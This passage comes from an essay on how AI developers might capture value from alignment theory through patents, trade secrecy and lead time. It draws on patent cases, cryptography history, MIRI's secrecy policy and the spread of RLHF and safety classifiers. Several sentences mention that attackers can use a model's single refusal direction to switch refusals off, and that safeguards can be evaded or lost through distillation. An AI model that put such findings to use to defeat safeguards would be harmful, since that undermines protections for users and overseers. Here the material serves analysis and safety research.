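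Recentive's patents allowed "any suitable machine learning technique". The company conceded that it had not improved machine learning itself, but argued that its models were special because they trained repeatedly on past events and updated their schedules as conditions changed. Judge Timothy Dyk answered that all machine learning works this way. He held that a patent is ineligible if it only applies generic machine learning to a new kind of data, without disclosing an improvement to the models.

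That left open whether a new learning algorithm would be eligible for a patent. Crouch (2025), in *“Do it on AI” claims are Abstract Ideas*, quotes Recentive's lawyer, who told the court at the hearing that the company had not claimed one because he feared the court would then have said it was claiming the mathematics. A developer with a safety theorem faces the same problem, because a claim broad enough to cover the theorem is a claim on mathematics, and a claim to using it with standard tools may be too generic.

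Dreyer and colleagues objected in their petition that nearly all software runs on conventional computers, so the court's approach would remove patent protection from software generally. They warned that inventors would turn to secrecy. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on December 8, 2025 (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp*, 2025).

The US Patent and Trademark Office has been friendlier to AI inventions. Its memo to examiners (USPTO, 2025) still lists mathematical concepts among three groups of abstract ideas, but *Ex parte Desjardins*, decided the next month, showed how a mathematical method can qualify. The application, which Cooley's *Ex Parte Desjardins* (2025) identifies as Google's, concerned training one model on several tasks in turn. A model that learns a second task often loses its skill at the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.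 Google's method adjusts the model's parameters for the new task while protecting its performance on the old one.

The office's appeal board had rejected the method as an abstract idea, but on September 26, 2025, a panel that included the office's new director, John Squires, overturned that rejection. Kim (2025) explained the reasoning to examiners in *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*. The claims recited mathematics, but they also reflected improvements, described in the application, to how the model itself operates, such as keeping old skills and using less storage. The office made the decision binding on its own staff on November 4, 2025. Google's claims were still rejected as obvious at that point, according to the USPTO's *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision* (2025).

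Judges don't have to follow the office's guidance, so a patent that an examiner grants under *Desjardins* could still fail in court. In January, Vakil and Wray (2026) warned in *Patent Eligibility Faces Widening Gap Between USPTO, Courts* that federal courts may not share the office's enthusiasm. The Supreme Court has shown little interest in settling the matter, and on November 16, 2026, it declined to hear two more challenges to the Federal Circuit's approach to computer-related inventions (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*).

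Congress could change the rules through the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee was due to examine in July 2026. That month, Osenga (2026) argued in *The Supreme Court Broke Patent Eligibility* that Congress could repair what the Court had done. The 2025 text of the bill would remove the exceptions judges have created to patent eligibility but would still bar a patent on a mathematical formula by itself, so it would help a developer with a training method far more than one with a theorem.

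European patent law excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such". In *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents*, the applicant used a neural network to recommend music and other files that would evoke similar emotions. The UK Supreme Court held on February 11, 2026 that a neural network is a computer program, whatever hardware it runs on. But it also held that a claim escapes the exclusion if it involves any hardware, which the court called a very low hurdle.

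Before judging whether an invention is new and inventive, the British patent office must now set aside features that contribute nothing to its technical character. The court sent the application back for that step, and the office refused it on October 1, 2026 for lack of an inventive step, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit regarding the patentability of AI*. In Britain, a safety theorem would therefore count toward novelty or inventiveness only so far as it contributed to an invention's technical character.

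### The five parts of a safety result

Under the American rules, the parts of a theoretical result fare very differently.

| Part | Can a patent cover it? |
|---|---|
| Statement | No, because it is mathematics |
| Proof | No, though copyright protects the wording of a proof or the text of a Lean file |
| Software | Possibly, if the claim sets out a specific improvement in how a model trains or runs |
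| Know-how | Only the part that the applicant can write down as a method |
| Application | Rarely for the findings about a model, possibly for a method of using them |

Suppose a developer proves that adding a certain penalty during training makes a network's features recoverable without the unrealistic assumptions of the classical theorems. A patent claim to "finding a network's features by solving the recovery problem" would probably be rejected as mathematics, and adding "on a computer" would not change that. The developer would do better to claim a method of training a language model with that penalty, then using a monitor that reads the features and halts a response when certain ones are active.

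That narrower claim has good precedents. Kim's list of eligible inventions includes a virus scanner and a system that monitors a network for suspicious activity, and a monitor for a model's internal activity is similar. A tool that only explains the network to a human reader would have a weaker case for eligibility, because the Federal Circuit often treats collecting and analyzing information as abstract. In either case, the application would have to explain how the method works, and rivals could use the theorem behind it for anything outside the claim.

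### Inventing around a claim and catching infringers

The Yale team also asked managers what limits the effectiveness of patents. Managers rated the most serious limit as competitors' ability to legally "invent around" a patent, or reach the same result by a method outside its claims. On the seven-point scale, they rated it 5.49 for processes and 5.09 for products.

A patent is especially easy to invent around when the underlying idea is general and unpatented. Early sparse autoencoders kept the number of active directions low by adding a penalty to the training objective. In 2024, OpenAI researchers published a version that drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest directions for each input. A patent whose claims required the penalty would not have covered the later version, although both rest on the superposition hypothesis.

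Infringement would also be hard to detect. A rival's training run happens on private computers, and the finished model may show little trace of which penalty its makers used. A patent holder might learn of the infringement from a published paper, a former employee or a model whose weights are public. To avoid detection, rivals could publish less about how they make their models safe, which would be a bad side effect of enforcement. A developer could also train its model in a country where the inventor has no patent.

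These limits reduce what a patent can earn. In Arrow's calculation, users of a new method would pay up to the amount it saves them. Suppose a patented checking method would save a rival $5 million, but a variant the patent doesn't cover would cost $1 million to develop. The rival would pay no more than $1 million for a license. If the rival could also copy the method secretly, with a one-in-ten chance of being caught and having to pay $5 million, the expected cost of copying would be $500,000. A rival that cared only about money would then pay at most $500,000 for a license, a tenth of the saving. American courts can triple damages for deliberate copying, which would raise the expected cost to $1.5 million, so the rival would again pay up to $1 million.

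### RSA and Schnorr signatures

Patents on applied mathematics can sometimes be profitable, as in cryptography. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, then at MIT, devised the RSA encryption method. It lets anyone send a secret message using a key that the recipient has published.

The recipient picks two primes, say 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33, which is made public. The recipient then chooses a public exponent, 3, and a private exponent, 7, whose product leaves remainder 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. To send the number 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64 and takes the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31. The recipient computes 31⁷, takes the remainder in the same way and gets 4 back. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, because anyone who can factor the public number can work out the private exponent.

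The theorem that makes RSA decryption work dates from the eighteenth century, and nobody could have patented it. MIT instead claimed a communications system with a channel, an encoder and a decoder that carried out the RSA method. It applied in December 1977, a few months after *Scientific American* had described the method. That was within the one-year grace period in the United States but too late in most other countries, so the patent covered only the United States. It ran from 1983 to 2000, and MIT licensed it to the inventors' company, RSA Data Security, which built a substantial business on it.

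The RSA patent was valuable because the usual limits on patents were weak in its case. Two programs can exchange RSA messages only if both use RSA, so infringement was easy to detect. Inventing around the patent was also hard once customers and standards had settled on RSA, because a different method would not have worked with everyone else's software. Some developers avoided RSA anyway. GnuPG, a free encryption program first fully released in 1999, left it out until the patent was about to expire.

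Claus Schnorr, a German mathematician, received an American patent in 1991 for a method of signing digital messages. The signer has a secret number *x* and publishes *y* = *gˣ*, where *g* is a public number and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. To sign a message, the signer picks a random *k*, computes *r* = *gᵏ*, and scrambles *r* and the message together into a number *e*. The signature is *r* together with *s* = *k* + *xe*. Anyone can check that *gˢ* equals *r* × *yᵉ*, but finding *x* from the published numbers would take far too long.

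The same year, the US government proposed another scheme, the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), and later offered it for free. DSA does a similar job with a clumsier equation that requires dividing by *k*. Schnorr maintained that it infringed his patent, but DSA and its later elliptic-curve version became the standards. Bitcoin launched in 2009 with the elliptic-curve version. Schnorr's patent expired in 2010, but Bitcoin did not add Schnorr signatures until 2021. One advantage of their simpler equation is that several people can easily combine their signatures into one.

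Cryptographers often blame the patent for this history. The timing fits, but a free government standard would have attracted users anyway, and the long delay after 2010 shows that habit mattered too. The case is still a warning for safety research, because a patent on the best method may lead an industry to adopt a worse one and keep it long after the patent expires.

For patent enforcement, the most important difference between an alignment method and RSA is that a rival's model doesn't have to be compatible with the developer's training. A safety method would be an exception if it became a shared standard, such as a common format for certificates that AI agents exchange before they cooperate.

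### What AI developers have patented

OpenAI had nine granted American patents by August 2024, according to IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024). IPKat, a patent law blog, reports that some were granted in only nine or ten months, and it guesses that OpenAI wanted them quickly so it could enforce them or use them in negotiations. The early patents cover things such as editing text, generating images from a description and connecting a model to outside software.

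Anthropic has about seventeen families of related patents but bought nearly all of them, according to PatentVest, a patent analysis company. The one it filed itself covers an agent that operates a computer. PatentVest is a commercial source, and its counts miss recent applications because applications are usually published 18 months after filing. But if it is right, Anthropic did not seek patents on the interpretability research it published in earlier years, including the work on Claude 3 Sonnet. PatentVest finds that both companies patent their products but not their science.

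Google's *Desjardins* application is closer to alignment. It covers a method that protects old skills while a model learns new ones. This might also preserve a model's safety training when its developer trains it further, although Google presented the method as a general improvement in machine learning.

OpenAI also pledges to "only use our patents defensively" in *Our approach to patents* (2025), first issued in October 2024. The pledge doesn't protect anyone who threatens or sues OpenAI over a claim, helps others do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users". *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024), by the patent law firm MBHB, describes these exceptions as broad. OpenAI does not define harm, so a competitor could hardly be sure of being protected.

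It is also unclear whether the pledge binds OpenAI. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor, doubts that it clearly has legal force and says OpenAI can still sue over copyright, trade secrets and contracts, according to Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge*. Courts have little experience with such promises, and the first ruling on one came from the UK High Court in a dispute between the vaccine makers Moderna and Pfizer/BioNTech, according to the journal article *OpenAI’s patent pledge*. Still, a company that keeps this promise earns nothing by excluding rivals that do not act against it from a patented safety method.

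### Other ways a patent can pay

A patent can be worth having even if it doesn't stop copying. The Carnegie Mellon team asked managers why they had patented their products. Besides preventing copying, their reasons included blocking rivals from patenting related inventions (82 percent), preventing lawsuits (59 percent), strengthening their position in negotiations (47 percent) and earning licensing revenue (28 percent). The percentages for process patents were lower.

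AI developers probably take out many of their patents to deter lawsuits and to bargain with rivals. A company that holds many patents is dangerous to sue, because it can sue back. Cohen and colleagues found that firms in industries such as semiconductors, where one product combines many patentable parts, often use patents to bring rivals to the negotiating table, and AI products are similar. But a patent works as a threat only if the other side thinks it could lose in court, so a patent on a visible product feature, where infringement is easier to prove, makes a better threat than one on a hidden training method. A developer that wanted patents to bargain with would do better to spend its legal budget on patenting product features than on patenting alignment research.

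Using patents to block rivals is a more serious risk to safety. A developer could patent several variants of a checking method to keep rivals from using the approach at all. That would raise its private return by making other companies' models harder to check.

Investors may also value patents. Dreyer and colleagues cite a study of patents from 1995 to 2020 that found investors valued AI patents 9 percent more than other patents. That figure comes from a party arguing for broader patent rights and covers AI patents in general, so it is weak evidence of what a patent on a theorem-based method is worth. Levin and colleagues suspected that patents matter more to small new firms. This may apply to a start-up that sells interpretability tools and has no models and few customers to offer an acquirer.

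### Prospects for each body of theory

Patents offer almost no protection for agent foundations research. Its main results are theorems about idealized reasoners, and the logical induction algorithm is too slow to be useful. A firm might one day patent a practical method based on such work, but the patent would cover only that method.

For formal verification, a patent might cover a new tool for checking software, but not a specification or a proof. Even a patent on the tool could be invalidated. In *Synopsys v. Mentor Graphics* (2016), the Federal Circuit rejected patents on turning a description of a circuit's behavior into a circuit design because an engineer could do it mentally. Detecting infringement might be easier here if companies show their certificates to customers, but a rival can usually avoid infringing by proving the same property with a different tool.

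Interpretability theory has the best prospects, because it can lead to specific ways of training and monitoring models, the kind of improvement *Desjardins* favors. But a developer would have to persuade the courts as well as the patent office, then detect infringement inside rivals' private systems while those rivals look for variants that avoid the patent. Patents on such methods might help a start-up raise money or find a buyer, but they are unlikely to earn a large developer more than a small part of what the theory is worth.

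## Secrecy and the ways results get out

A theorem that can't be patented can still be a trade secret. The main American statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, defines a *trade secret* as business or technical information that has economic value because others don't know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The definition includes formulas and methods, with no exception for mathematics. The owner doesn't have to file anything, and the protection lasts as long as the information stays secret.

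Trade secret law helps only against people who get the information improperly, such as by stealing it or breaking a promise of confidence. It does not stop a rival from discovering the same thing independently or learning it by taking apart a product. Secrecy therefore suits processes better than products. Someone who uses a chatbot, for example, cannot see how its maker trained it.

In the Carnegie Mellon survey, Cohen and colleagues asked managers why they had not patented a recent invention, and 24 percent said the most important reason was the information a patent reveals. A chemical company researcher told the team that if an invention was a process and hard to police, the company would "take a second look before patenting".

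Secrets still get out often enough to lead to lawsuits. Trade secret disputes made up 43 percent of intellectual property lawsuits in a sample of 530 firms that Cohen and colleagues cite.

### Which parts stay inside

Suppose again that a developer proves that a certain training penalty makes a network's features recoverable, but this time keeps the result secret. If a single researcher tells a rival what the theorem states, the rival can try the penalty the next day without seeing the proof.

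The training code is easier to guard, because the company's servers can record who copies it. A few people learn the know-how over months of failed runs, such as how strong to make the penalty, when to switch it on and which recovered features to distrust. The application, a monitor that reads the features of the developer's own model, would be of little use to a rival even if it leaked.

Cohen and colleagues report that chemical firms sometimes patent some elements of an invention and keep others secret. An AI developer could similarly publish the theorem behind a safety result and keep the code and know-how secret. It would get credit for the discovery and give up only the part that was likely to get out anyway.

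### Publication

Most theory gets out because the researchers who proved it publish it. They build their careers on papers, and AI companies used to let them publish fairly freely. Google DeepMind has become stricter. *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025) summarizes a Financial Times report citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described tougher vetting of papers and said it was meant to protect the company's lead.

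Google DeepMind's publication rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. They also made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in Google's products or reveal valuable techniques, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. One of its researchers could not imagine the company releasing its 2017 paper on the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, today (Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025).

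An embargo only delays a leak. If specialists can use a theorem as soon as they read it, a six-month delay gives the company at most a six-month head start. The rule about product weaknesses may matter more for safety. Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controls whether a model refuses requests, and attackers can use a finding like this to switch refusals off. If a company found the same thing in its own commercial model, a rule like DeepMind's could delay the paper even though other companies would benefit from the warning.

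Restrictions on publishing may also drive away the people who know the secrets. Zeki Data, which tracks technical staff through public information, estimates that in the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, and that in the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. Its founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. The timing is weak evidence that the rules caused the decline, because staff who spoke to Nolan also blamed low morale, large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public.

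### Staff who change employer

Zeki found that 25 percent of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Google's Gemini models and co-wrote the transformer paper, left for OpenAI. Within a day, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein model AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. Alignment theorists move too. Evan Hubinger, who published theoretical work on alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2020, later joined Anthropic.

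California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does little to slow the spread of results when researchers change jobs. Since 1872 its law has voided nearly all contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. Its courts also refuse to block a job move merely because the new job would inevitably draw on the old employer's secrets. British courts do enforce reasonable non-compete clauses, and press reports in 2025 described DeepMind holding some of its British staff to such clauses for up to a year.

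A departing employee in California still may not disclose or use trade secrets, but an employer usually needs evidence such as copied files to win. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, sued Uber in 2017 after an engineer downloaded about 14,000 files before he left. Uber settled the next year for shares worth about $245 million. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to get source code and other secrets. A federal judge dismissed the first complaint in February 2026 because it described the former employees' conduct but included too little about OpenAI's, though she let xAI file a new one.

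Arrow thought that legal protection for information would always be partial because it is so hard to define an item of information and distinguish it from similar ones. A theorem is easier to define than most secrets, since a mathematician can state it exactly, but its use is harder to trace. If only one of 20 plausible training penalties works and each costs $1 million to test, a company testing them in random order would need 10.5 trials on average. A researcher who knew from the theorem which one works could persuade a new employer to test it first. To a court, that choice would look like luck, though it would save the employer about $9.5 million on average.

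### Released models and theft

Customers can learn something about a model by questioning it. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 using ordinary queries. Rivals can also train a model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic argued that models built this way were unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards.

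Techniques such as distillation copy what a model does without revealing the theory that shaped it. A rival could use distillation to copy a model's coding skill and learn nothing about the penalty used in its training. A developer that publishes its model's weights reveals more, because outsiders who find an unusually clear set of features might guess that the training method was special.

Results that a developer keeps secret can still be stolen. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for copying files about Google's AI supercomputers while he was involved with technology companies in China. A theorem would be easier to steal. A large model's weights take up so much storage that a developer can protect them by limiting how fast data leaves its servers, but this wouldn't protect a theorem,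 which is short enough to send in a text message.

### The cryptographic findings of 2026

In 2026, AI companies tried to keep a theoretical discovery secret because it was dangerous. At least three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, told the US government, including the National Security Agency (NSA), that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics that protects encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that they had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal it. VandeHei reports that the companies and the government had been talking since the summer, and that the secret lasted for months.

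By late November, outsiders were speculating that the companies were hiding results too dangerous to publish, as Cook (2026) reported in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*. They had noticed that cryptography was missing from the fields in which AI had recently helped to prove theorems. Cook, a consultant in applied mathematics, was doubtful, because an attack on a cipher needs a new idea, while many of the recent proofs had only confirmed what experts already believed.

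On December 2 the NSA referred to the discoveries when it told the operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The Financial Times reported the next day that AI companies had made the discoveries. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a British official, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed to the newspaper that the discovery was new and valid. His agency added that it concerned algorithms currently in use.

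In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

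The result's existence and general subject thus became public within months, while the method has stayed private so far. This is roughly what one would expect from the division into parts. Conditions also favored secrecy, because the government wanted the method hidden and publishing it would have helped criminals. A company with a new safety theorem would have less help keeping it secret and more reason to talk about it.

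Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, doubts that such secrets can last. The day before the joint statement, she wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a handful of AI laboratories. She supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, but she opposes slowing the research because that would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She has a commercial interest in the subject, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the companies' announcement supports her point. Two of them found weaknesses separately within months, and a company gains little from a secret if its rivals keep rediscovering it.

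The companies also said they were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A developer that sells access to a model capable of proving new theorems faces a similar problem with alignment theory, because its own customers might use the model to find a result it is keeping secret.

The same companies publish discoveries that do less immediate harm. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. The choice between publishing and hiding seems to have depended on who could be hurt rather than who could profit.

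### Withholding results for safety

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Garrabrant and colleagues developed logical induction, also chose secrecy for reasons other than profit. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of its results would stay internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

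MIRI worried that a good theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. It thought publishing something like interval arithmetic would be safe, because computing an upper and lower bound for every result makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory also makes reasoning more reliable, but it became central to the development of machine learning. MIRI thought it was very hard to tell in advance whether a new insight would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Its researchers also reported that they thought more freely in closed meetings, where they did not have to consider how outsiders might use an idea.

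MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit people, get feedback and raise money, and thought others might find the same results in the meantime. Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported that the main secret program had "largely failed". Nate Soares, the executive director, was unsure whether to blame the institute's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. Most of MIRI's other research also stayed private, but it published some, including Cartesian frames, a new mathematical framework for thinking about agents.

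The published work seems to have had more influence. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee wrote that many ideas from the Agent Foundations team had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. That is one insider's opinion, and the secret program might have failed just as badly if its work had been published. MIRI did show that a small, committed group can keep theory private for years. But outsiders have little reason to steal ideas from a failing program, and MIRI had no customers to reassure.

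### Selling a secret theorem

A developer that cannot fully use a theorem might want to license it to others. Arrow described a paradox that makes this difficult. A buyer does not know what information is worth until seeing it, and by then the buyer has it for free.

Suppose the developer offers to sell a rival its theorem about the training penalty for $3 million. If the developer won't reveal the theorem, the rival has to guess its value. Arrow suggested that a buyer might estimate this from the average value of similar information in the past. If one safety theorem in ten is worth $10 million to the rival and the rest are worth nothing, the average is $1 million, so the rival offers no more than that. Developers with worthless theorems would accept, while a developer with a valuable one might prefer to keep it. Once buyers realize this, they will offer even less. If the developer reveals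 the theorem, the rival learns which penalty works and can use it without paying.

Arrow noted that the problem disappears if the seller keeps legal control over the use of the information, as a patent holder does. Nobody can patent a general theorem, so the developer would need a contract, and could ask the rival to sign a nondisclosure agreement before seeing the result. The rival might well refuse, because its own researchers could be close to the same result and signing would expose it to a lawsuit over their work. Even if the rival signed, the developer would struggle to find out whether it was using the result in private training runs.

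A machine-checked proof solves only part of the problem. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, notes that a complete attack on a signature scheme is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see that it recovers secret keys. A seller could even keep the code and demonstrate the attack on a key that the buyer had chosen. Subtler results are harder to verify. A proof in Lean helps, but human experts often still have to check whether the theorem's statement captures what it should. The buyer of the penalty theorem would therefore need to read the statement, which is the valuable part. Hiding the proof would not help the seller, because a rival that knows the penalty works has little reason to pay for the proof.

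The paradox is weaker when stating a result does not reveal the method behind it. The main theorem of logical induction is that *some* algorithm meets the criterion, and a reader could not build one from that statement alone. A developer could similarly claim to have a check that finds a certain kind of flaw in any model within an hour, and charge for the check itself. It could also run the check as a service without handing over the method, but its customers would then have to let a competitor look inside their models.

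Donors to MIRI faced the same problem, since they could not inspect most of the research they were funding. They still gave more than $6 million in 2020. They could judge MIRI by its published work, much as Arrow's buyer relies on past experience. A developer with a record of useful published theorems might likewise find buyers for a secret theorem, but it would have to give away many results to build that record.

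### Whether craft protects theory

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argue in *Old Moats for New Models* that AI developers' knowledge is protected mainly by secrecy and by being hard to explain, and much less by patents. Anyone could read the transformer paper, but training a large model also takes an intuition for choosing a design, preparing data and fixing problems, which staff develop through experience and textbooks seldom cover. Azoulay and colleagues compare this to early genetic engineering. Its science was public, but it spread slowly for years because newcomers had to learn it by working alongside the pioneers. Developers can also keep their models' weights and the details of their training data private.

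The three economists call this conclusion "guarded", because engineers will carry knowledge between companies as AI talent becomes less scarce. They do not expect secrecy or patents to keep innovative newcomers out for long.

Azoulay and colleagues' argument applies poorly to a finished theorem. They list mathematics and statistics among the principles that students learn at university and that every company can use. A published theorem is available to every company in the same way, however much effort it took to discover.

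Unfinished theory is more like a craft, because it is hard to pass on. MIRI's 2018 announcement gives the example of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electricity and magnetism but could convey it only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed those intuitions in three lines of mathematics, which physicists could learn and build on. Alignment theory probably goes through a similar change. While researchers are still confused, their ideas are hard for a rival to take but also hard for their employer to use. Once someone states a result precisely enough to apply it to a real model, it becomes valuable, but it also becomes easy to copy.

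Know-how matters again when a developer applies the theorem. A rival may learn the right penalty in a day but still need months to make it work in its own model, and during those months the developer that already knows how to do this has an advantage.

### How much secrecy could protect in each field

Developers can keep results in agent foundations secret, but doing so earns them almost nothing because the main results have no direct application. If the field does produce a theorem that a company can use, the valuable part will probably be a short statement that one departing researcher could take to a competitor.

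In formal verification, a developer can hide its software for finding proofs and its staff's skill in writing specifications. It has less and less reason to hide the proofs. Hiding the specification would make verification much less valuable, because customers and regulators cannot tell what a proof guarantees without reading the specification.

Of the areas of alignment theory, interpretability has the most that can be kept secret. A developer can keep a dictionary of one model's features private for as long as it keeps the weights private, and the practical skill of building one for as long as its staff stay. The general theory is much harder to keep secret, because researchers at many companies and universities work on the same questions. A developer that wanted to hide its answers would have to stop its own researchers from publishing and hope that few of them left for a competitor.

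## Lead time before rivals catch up

Even after a secret gets out, rivals need time to put it to use. A head start can therefore pay for a result that neither patents nor secrecy protects for long, but only if the developer starts earning from the result before its rivals finish copying it. The Yale managers rated a head start the best protection for processes.

A developer that keeps a theorem secret for a short time gains a lead only if it starts using the theorem before the secret gets out. Suppose every company needs 18 months to build a training method from the theorem. If the developer publishes the theorem on the day it proves it, they all finish together and it has no lead. If it keeps the theorem secret for six months and starts building at once, it leads by six months. If it keeps the theorem secret for six months but finds no use for it until the third year, it has no lead, because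 its rivals already know the theorem by then.

### Learning from human feedback

In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system toward a goal that nobody can write as a formula. A person watches two short clips of the system's behavior and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that predicts these choices. If clips A and B score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is *eᵃ*/(*eᵃ* + *eᵇ*), so scores of 2 and 1 give A a 73 percent chance. The system then practices until it earns high scores. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

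Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a training method, not a theorem, but the whole idea was public from the start, as a published theorem would be. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" described it in 2017. OpenAI applied it to language models in 2019 and made models trained this way the default for its paying API customers in January 2022. Anthropic, whose founders included two of the 2017 researchers, described an assistant trained the same way in April 2022, and DeepMind followed in September.

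OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, about three and a half months before Anthropic released Claude on March 14, 2023, and Google opened Bard a week later. By the end of January, ChatGPT had gained an estimated 100 million users. OpenAI had a longer lead in paid chatbots. It began charging $20 a month for a better version of ChatGPT on February 1, 2023. Anthropic did not sell a subscription to Claude until September 2023, and Google did not charge for a better version of its chatbot until February 2024. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 with a detailed account of its human-feedback training.

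Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gave OpenAI no lead by itself, because Anthropic and DeepMind were both using it before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI profited from being first to turn it into a popular product. ChatGPT launched nearly five and a half years after "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" appeared in June 2017. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a dollar earned on launch day was worth about 60 cents when the paper came out.

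### Two newer safety methods

OpenAI published a method called deliberative alignment on December 20, 2024. It teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI first had a model answer difficult requests with the relevant rules in the prompt. It then trained on those answers with the rules removed from the prompts, so that the model learned to recall the rules unaided. Finally, another model that could see the rules graded its answers. In May 2025, Amazon researchers and academic colleagues described a similar method, in which several AI models debate how the rules apply and produce reasoning for other models to learn from. They tested it on other companies' open models, so their paper does not show that Amazon used it in its own products.

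On January 31, 2025, Anthropic published constitutional classifiers, which are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, has a model generate many examples of each, and trains the filters on them. In its tests, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safeguards from 86 percent to 4.4 percent and increased the computing power needed to run the model by about 24 percent. On April 16, OpenAI announced a monitor for its o3 and o4-mini models that also works from written safety rules and looks for conversations about biological weapons. Anthropic made its classifiers a standing safeguard on May 22, five weeks after OpenAI's announcement, when it released Claude Opus 4.

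| Method | First developer's report | Another developer's report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback in a commercial language model | OpenAI, January 2022 | Anthropic, April 2022 | 2.5 months |
| Deliberative alignment | OpenAI, December 2024 | Amazon, May 2025 | 5 months |
| Constitutional classifiers | Anthropic, January 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | 2.5 months |

These gaps are between announcements, and companies usually work on a method for months before they announce it. OpenAI had used classifiers to filter content since 2022 and may well have designed its monitor without any help from Anthropic's paper. Independent work shortens a lead just as copying does. In all three cases the developers also chose to publish their methods, and they might have kept a longer lead with a secret one. Still, the gaps are much shorter than the one to three years that most managers in the Yale survey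 expected a rival to need for a major new process.

### How long a better model stays ahead

The gap between the best proprietary models and the best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, is a broader measure of leads in AI. Once an open-weight model matches a proprietary one, customers can get the same ability from any company that hosts the open-weight model.

For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a public proprietary model first reaching the same score and the open-weight model's release. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4, 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on December 3, 93 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight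 model, was 177 days behind.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, uses a different index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in hacking and computer security. Public tests may also understate how far open-weight models lag, since *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and only 4 to 6 months on public ones.

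All these figures are for whole models, which take computing power, data and engineering to match. Rivals can copy a published theorem faster, but a lead from a secret theorem could last longer because they may not know it exists. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so a developer's internal lead can be longer than its lead in the market.

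### Whether AI shortens the lead on theory

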